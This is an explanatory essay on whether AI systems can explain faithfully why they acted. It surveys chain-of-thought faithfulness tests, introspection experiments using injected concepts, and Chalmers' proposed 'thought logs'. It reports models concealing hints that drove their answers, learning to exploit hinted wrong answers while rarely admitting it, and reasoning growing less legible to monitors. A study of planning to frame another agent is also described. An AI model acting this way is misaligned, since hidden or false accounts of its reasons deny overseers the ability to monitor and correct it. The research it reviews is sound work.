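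The experiment shows that a persuader can succeed with people without finding out what they know. It is less clear why o3 failed against the program. It may have modeled the listener poorly, but it may instead have had trouble planning several messages ahead or dealing with a partner that reveals nothing unless asked. Each figure for human targets also comes from only 18 to 62 games. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so newer models may do better.

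*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether language models can plan actions, without conversation, that will give another agent a particular belief. For example, an agent that wanted to frame another for its own misdeed might leave some evidence in view and hide the rest. The best current models could make such plans, and they succeeded more often when the change of belief wasn't deceptive. They couldn't have succeeded through rhetoric or by saying a lot, so their success is better evidence than a persuasive chat that they can work out what someone else will come to believe.

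Persuasion also differs from explanation because a persuader can succeed with false claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. Listeners whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to suspect the partner of making things up. A listener's impression is therefore a poor test of an explanation, and an exam like the one the Turkish students took is a better one.

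## Can a machine say truly why it, or another agent, acted?

An exam can show whether an explanation taught the listener something, but not whether the speaker gave his real reason. Suppose a manager hires a woman because she went to his old university, then tells a colleague that he hired her for her references. Even if the references are excellent and the colleague learns something about hiring, the explanation isn't faithful, because the manager would have hired her without them.

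Dennett's distinction between competence and comprehension helps explain how an agent can act well without being able to give its reasons, though he thinks comprehension comes in degrees. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason for doing this is that the chick will then get all the food its foster parents bring, but the chick doesn't know that. Natural selection favoured chicks that behaved this way. A machine that only acted well would be like the cuckoo. To explain itself faithfully, it would also need access to whatever produced its action, and words to describe it.

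### Why an execution and not a murder?

The commentators who brought up the sheriff and the contract killer also wrote that people will expect a machine to justify choosing one interpretation of a scene over another. They recommended building programs that reach their answers by the same steps people use, because users could then follow the reasoning.

An inverse-planning program can take its justification directly from its calculation. Suppose it sees a man in a sheriff's uniform point a gun at a prisoner, wait until the clock strikes noon, and fire. It considers two explanations, an execution and a contract killing, and starts by treating the killing as ten times as likely. An executioner would wear the uniform with probability 0.9 and a contract killer with probability 0.03, so the uniform multiplies the odds of an execution by 30. An executioner would wait for the appointed hour with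 probability 0.8, while a killer who wants to get away would wait with probability 0.1, so the wait multiplies the odds by 8:

odds of an execution = 1/10 × 30 × 8 = 24

The program can then repeat the calculation without each piece of evidence to see how much it mattered.

| Evidence used | Probability of an execution |
|---|---|
| Uniform and wait | 0.96 |
| Wait only | 0.44 |
| Uniform only | 0.75 |

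The machine can report that it chose "execution" mainly because of the uniform, and that it would have leaned towards "murder" without the uniform. This explanation is faithful because these numbers produced the answer. The explanation may still be wrong about the man, who could have stolen the uniform.

If a language model supplied the numbers, as in AutoToM, the program can faithfully report that its answer depended on the figure of 0.03, but not why the language model produced that figure. Someone could ask the language model, but would then need to know whether its explanation was faithful.

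### Carrying the one

A language model learns to explain methods from people who describe their own, so its explanation may not match what it does. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of its internal components estimated the sum, while others computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

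Unfaithful explanations matter more when they hide a bad reason. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that biased them toward a particular answer. In some, the correct answer to every worked example was option A, and in others the user suggested an answer. The biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer and found only one that mentioned the bias.

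In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each model answered the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged this:

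faithfulness = switches where the model acknowledged the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

On average over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, after a correction for switches to the hinted answer that would have happened by chance. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint for brevity. The researchers also rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do so on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

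These scores are low, but higher than those of older models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influence them. It suggests that rewarding correct answers during training may encourage this.

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1 and more recent reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice as often as in Chen's study. But the score depends heavily on the grading method. The overall rate was 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the chains of thought, and 82.6% under an automatic procedure that combined keyword rules with another model. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Scores from different studies therefore can't establish a trend unless the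 studies grade in the same way.

The final answers that users read may reveal much less than the chain of thought. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. These figures come from keyword searches, which can't distinguish admitting reliance on a hint from repeating it. But they suggest that a model can often put an influence into words and still leave it out of its answer.

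Even a chain of thought that mentions the relevant factors may play no part in the decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' internal activity, which found that the models settled on an answer early but kept writing out reasoning as if they were still deciding.

A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so these tests may underestimate how much a chain of thought reveals about harder tasks. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing. The models then almost always revealed that they were using the hints. Developers can't rely on models needing to write out their reasoning indefinitely, because a more capable model can do more of it without writing it down. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model's written reasoning had become less informative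 to monitors.

### Do people know their own reasons?

People also give reasons that had little to do with what they did. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one mentioned position when explaining the choice, and almost everyone denied that it had affected them when the researchers asked.

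In other experiments, Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same reasons as the people who had been in it. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the theories they would apply to anyone else, which is to say with their intuitive psychology. Such an explanation is often right, because the theories are often right, but an outsider could have given it too.

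A good test of self-knowledge is whether someone explains or predicts her own behaviour better than an equally well-informed outsider. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues applied this test to language models. They trained Llama-3-70B to predict facts about its own replies, such as what the second character would be, and trained GPT-4o on the same records of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions were correct 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o's 31.8%, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. The method failed on more complex tasks.

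Llama may have worked out what it would reply and then picked out the second character of that reply. This is the method of simulation theory, which the model applies to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that this method doesn't require the model to represent anything about its own internal states.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study in which models seemed to know about their internal activity. The study sorted sentences into two groups by the activity they produced in a model, and showed that the model could learn from examples which group a new sentence belonged to. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that were given only a basic encoding of the words, and these did at least as well as the model, so the model had no advantage over an outsider in this test.

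### Planting a thought

To check a report about an internal state, a researcher needs to know what the state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by creating the state himself. He recorded a model's activity just before it replied to a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He treated the difference as the model's representation of dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it noticed one, and changed its activity:

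new activity = ordinary activity + strength × representation of the word

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own text. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. But sometimes an injection influenced a reply that denied it. After an injection of "ocean", one reply denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

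Another of Lindsey's experiments has a human counterpart. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed the swap in about a quarter of cases at most, and many of those who missed it explained why they preferred the face in their hand. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's earlier reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the representation of bread into the model's internal activity before that reply, it tended to say it had meant to write the word. So the model seems to use its earlier internal activity as well as the text, which makes this the experiment closest to asking a model why it acted.

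Other researchers doubt that models know what has been injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large open models with 821 words. When the word was injected at the most effective layer, Qwen3-235B reported a thought in 53.9% of usable replies, but it named the right word in at most 13.9% at any layer. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". They argue that the models notice that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was, as the shoppers guessed at their reasons. The right word may come up only because the injection makes the model more likely to say it.

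Singh and colleagues questioned whether models detect the injection at all. In some trials, they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a subject. Two open models that had passed Lindsey's test often reported an injected thought in these trials. They still couldn't tell these prompts from real injections when "manipulated text" was one of the possible answers. A simple detector of unusually strong activity could also pass Lindsey's test without representing what the activity was about.

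In small models, the explanation can be even simpler. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. This bias can't explain Lindsey's results, since he tested for it and Claude Opus 4 is much larger. But outside researchers can't repeat his experiment on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't give them access to its internal activity.

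A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that normally denied that a concept had been injected, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection. After they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected, which seems to contradict the claim that models only detect that something is odd. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection could have made the model more likely to name the right concept without recognising it.

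Researchers disagree about what introspection is in people, which makes it hard to set a standard for machines. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some philosophers and psychologists think introspection is closely related to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion. Most of these experiments test whether a model notices an unusual state, which it could do reliably without knowing why it recommended one candidate over another.

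### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to identify which of a language model's internal representations the model can put into words. Their report, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes its central idea from a theory of human consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* According to this theory, the brain makes a small part of the information it processes available to many systems at once, and people can report only this part.

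For each word the model knows, the researchers looked for a direction in its internal activity that makes it more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to find what the model is ready to say in general, rather than only in one context. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" was prominent in its activity just before it answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby".

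To find out whether other parts of a representation could have the same effect, they split each concept's representation into a part made of these word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation.

| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the model's five most likely answers |
|---|---|
| The word direction itself | 88% |
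| The part of the concept made of word directions | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

When they prevented the remainder from affecting the word directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero. So most of what the model represents about a concept doesn't reach its reports.

Another experiment is an example of competence without comprehension. The model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked for the next word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" wasn't among the concepts it was ready to report. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" was among them. The model used the grammatical category both times, but put it into a reportable form only when the question required it. Similarly, a person can speak correctly but have to stop and think to name the rule.

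If the model can report some of what it uses, training its reports might also change its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that directly. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. This is good evidence that a model's words and actions can depend on the same representations. But the method used to find these representations mostly detects concepts that fit into a single unit of the model's vocabulary, so it may miss reasons, which usually take more than one word to express.

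### Logging beliefs and goals

A list of the concepts active in a system can be dangerously ambiguous. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be considering killing humans or considering a rule against it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers need to find whole statements and the system's attitude to each one. The attitude matters because a system that believes a war has begun is very different from one whose goal is war.

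He proposes a thought log, in which a separate program examines an AI system's internal workings and records its beliefs and goals over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. An extended version would link each entry to the earlier ones that led to it. A user could then compare the chess program's stated reason with the log. If the stated reason was to protect a pawn, but no entry about the pawn led to the move, the explanation would probably be unfaithful.

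To write such a log, researchers need a rule for deciding what an internal state represents. They can look at what causes the state, so that activity which reliably occurs when a black piece is on a certain square represents that piece. They can also look at the state's effects. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods on a network that had learned the board game Othello. They found activity that matched the colours of the pieces on the board. When they changed this activity to represent a white piece instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

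Other results look less like beliefs. Researchers can edit a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it will then advise tourists to fly to Rome. But when asked which tower Rome has, the edited model may not mention the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers also notes that these methods cover beliefs much better than goals, and that each search tests only for statements the researchers thought of in advance.

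Very different combinations of goals and planning can produce the same behaviour, and inverse planning can't tell them apart. Looking inside the system should help, but somebody still has to decide which internal states count as goals. Chalmers suggests a rule that, roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about, assuming its beliefs were true. He admits that there is no complete theory of this kind yet.

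The log doesn't require a system to have a mind. Chalmers uses "goal" loosely enough that a thermostat set to 70 degrees has the goal of keeping the room at that temperature, even though the thermostat is no worse off if the room stays cold.

### Tools or colleagues

This difference between having a goal and having something at stake is central to Dennett and Lambert's warning about responsibility. They wrote in 2017 that even the most powerful AI systems were intelligent tools, not colleagues. People may come to rely on what these systems know, they argued, but shouldn't give them moral authority, because the systems have no "skin in the game". They thought simulated interests were not enough, but that engineers might one day build a machine with real ones.

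One reply is that machines may already have interests. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini have argued that some programs built around language models have beliefs and desires, and that on several leading theories of well-being their lives can therefore go better or worse. Their argument depends on whether the programs really have desires or have goals only in the sense that a thermostat does, and the experiments on introspection can't settle that. Even if the argument succeeds, the interests would have to be of the right kind, since a program that wants to finish a task may lose nothing if it gives a patient bad advice.

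A good adviser may also not need a stake. Judges are supposed to withdraw from cases in which they have one, and a doctor who earns nothing from an operation may give better advice about it. But we trust a disinterested judge partly because she can lose her position or reputation if she judges badly. Dennett and Lambert's argument is strongest here, since it isn't clear what a machine could lose that would matter to it. They proposed holding the people who use the machine strictly liable for any harm.

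A more modest reply is that a colleague is someone you can exchange reasons with, whether or not she has anything at stake. If she rejects an application because a reference is missing, the applicant can send the reference and expect her to reconsider. A machine could be a colleague in this sense if its stated reasons were faithful. If it blamed the missing reference but had rejected the application for something else, sending the reference would change nothing, and the machine might produce another reason. Language models' low scores on the hint tests are therefore a better argument against treating them as colleagues than their lack of interests, and engineers can work on making their stated reasons more faithful.

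Dennett and Lambert also wanted developers to disclose every known gap in a machine's abilities, and machines to teach users about these limits before helping them. A machine can do this without introspecting. Developers can measure how often a model fails to mention hints it used, and the model can report that figure to a user who asks why it chose an answer.
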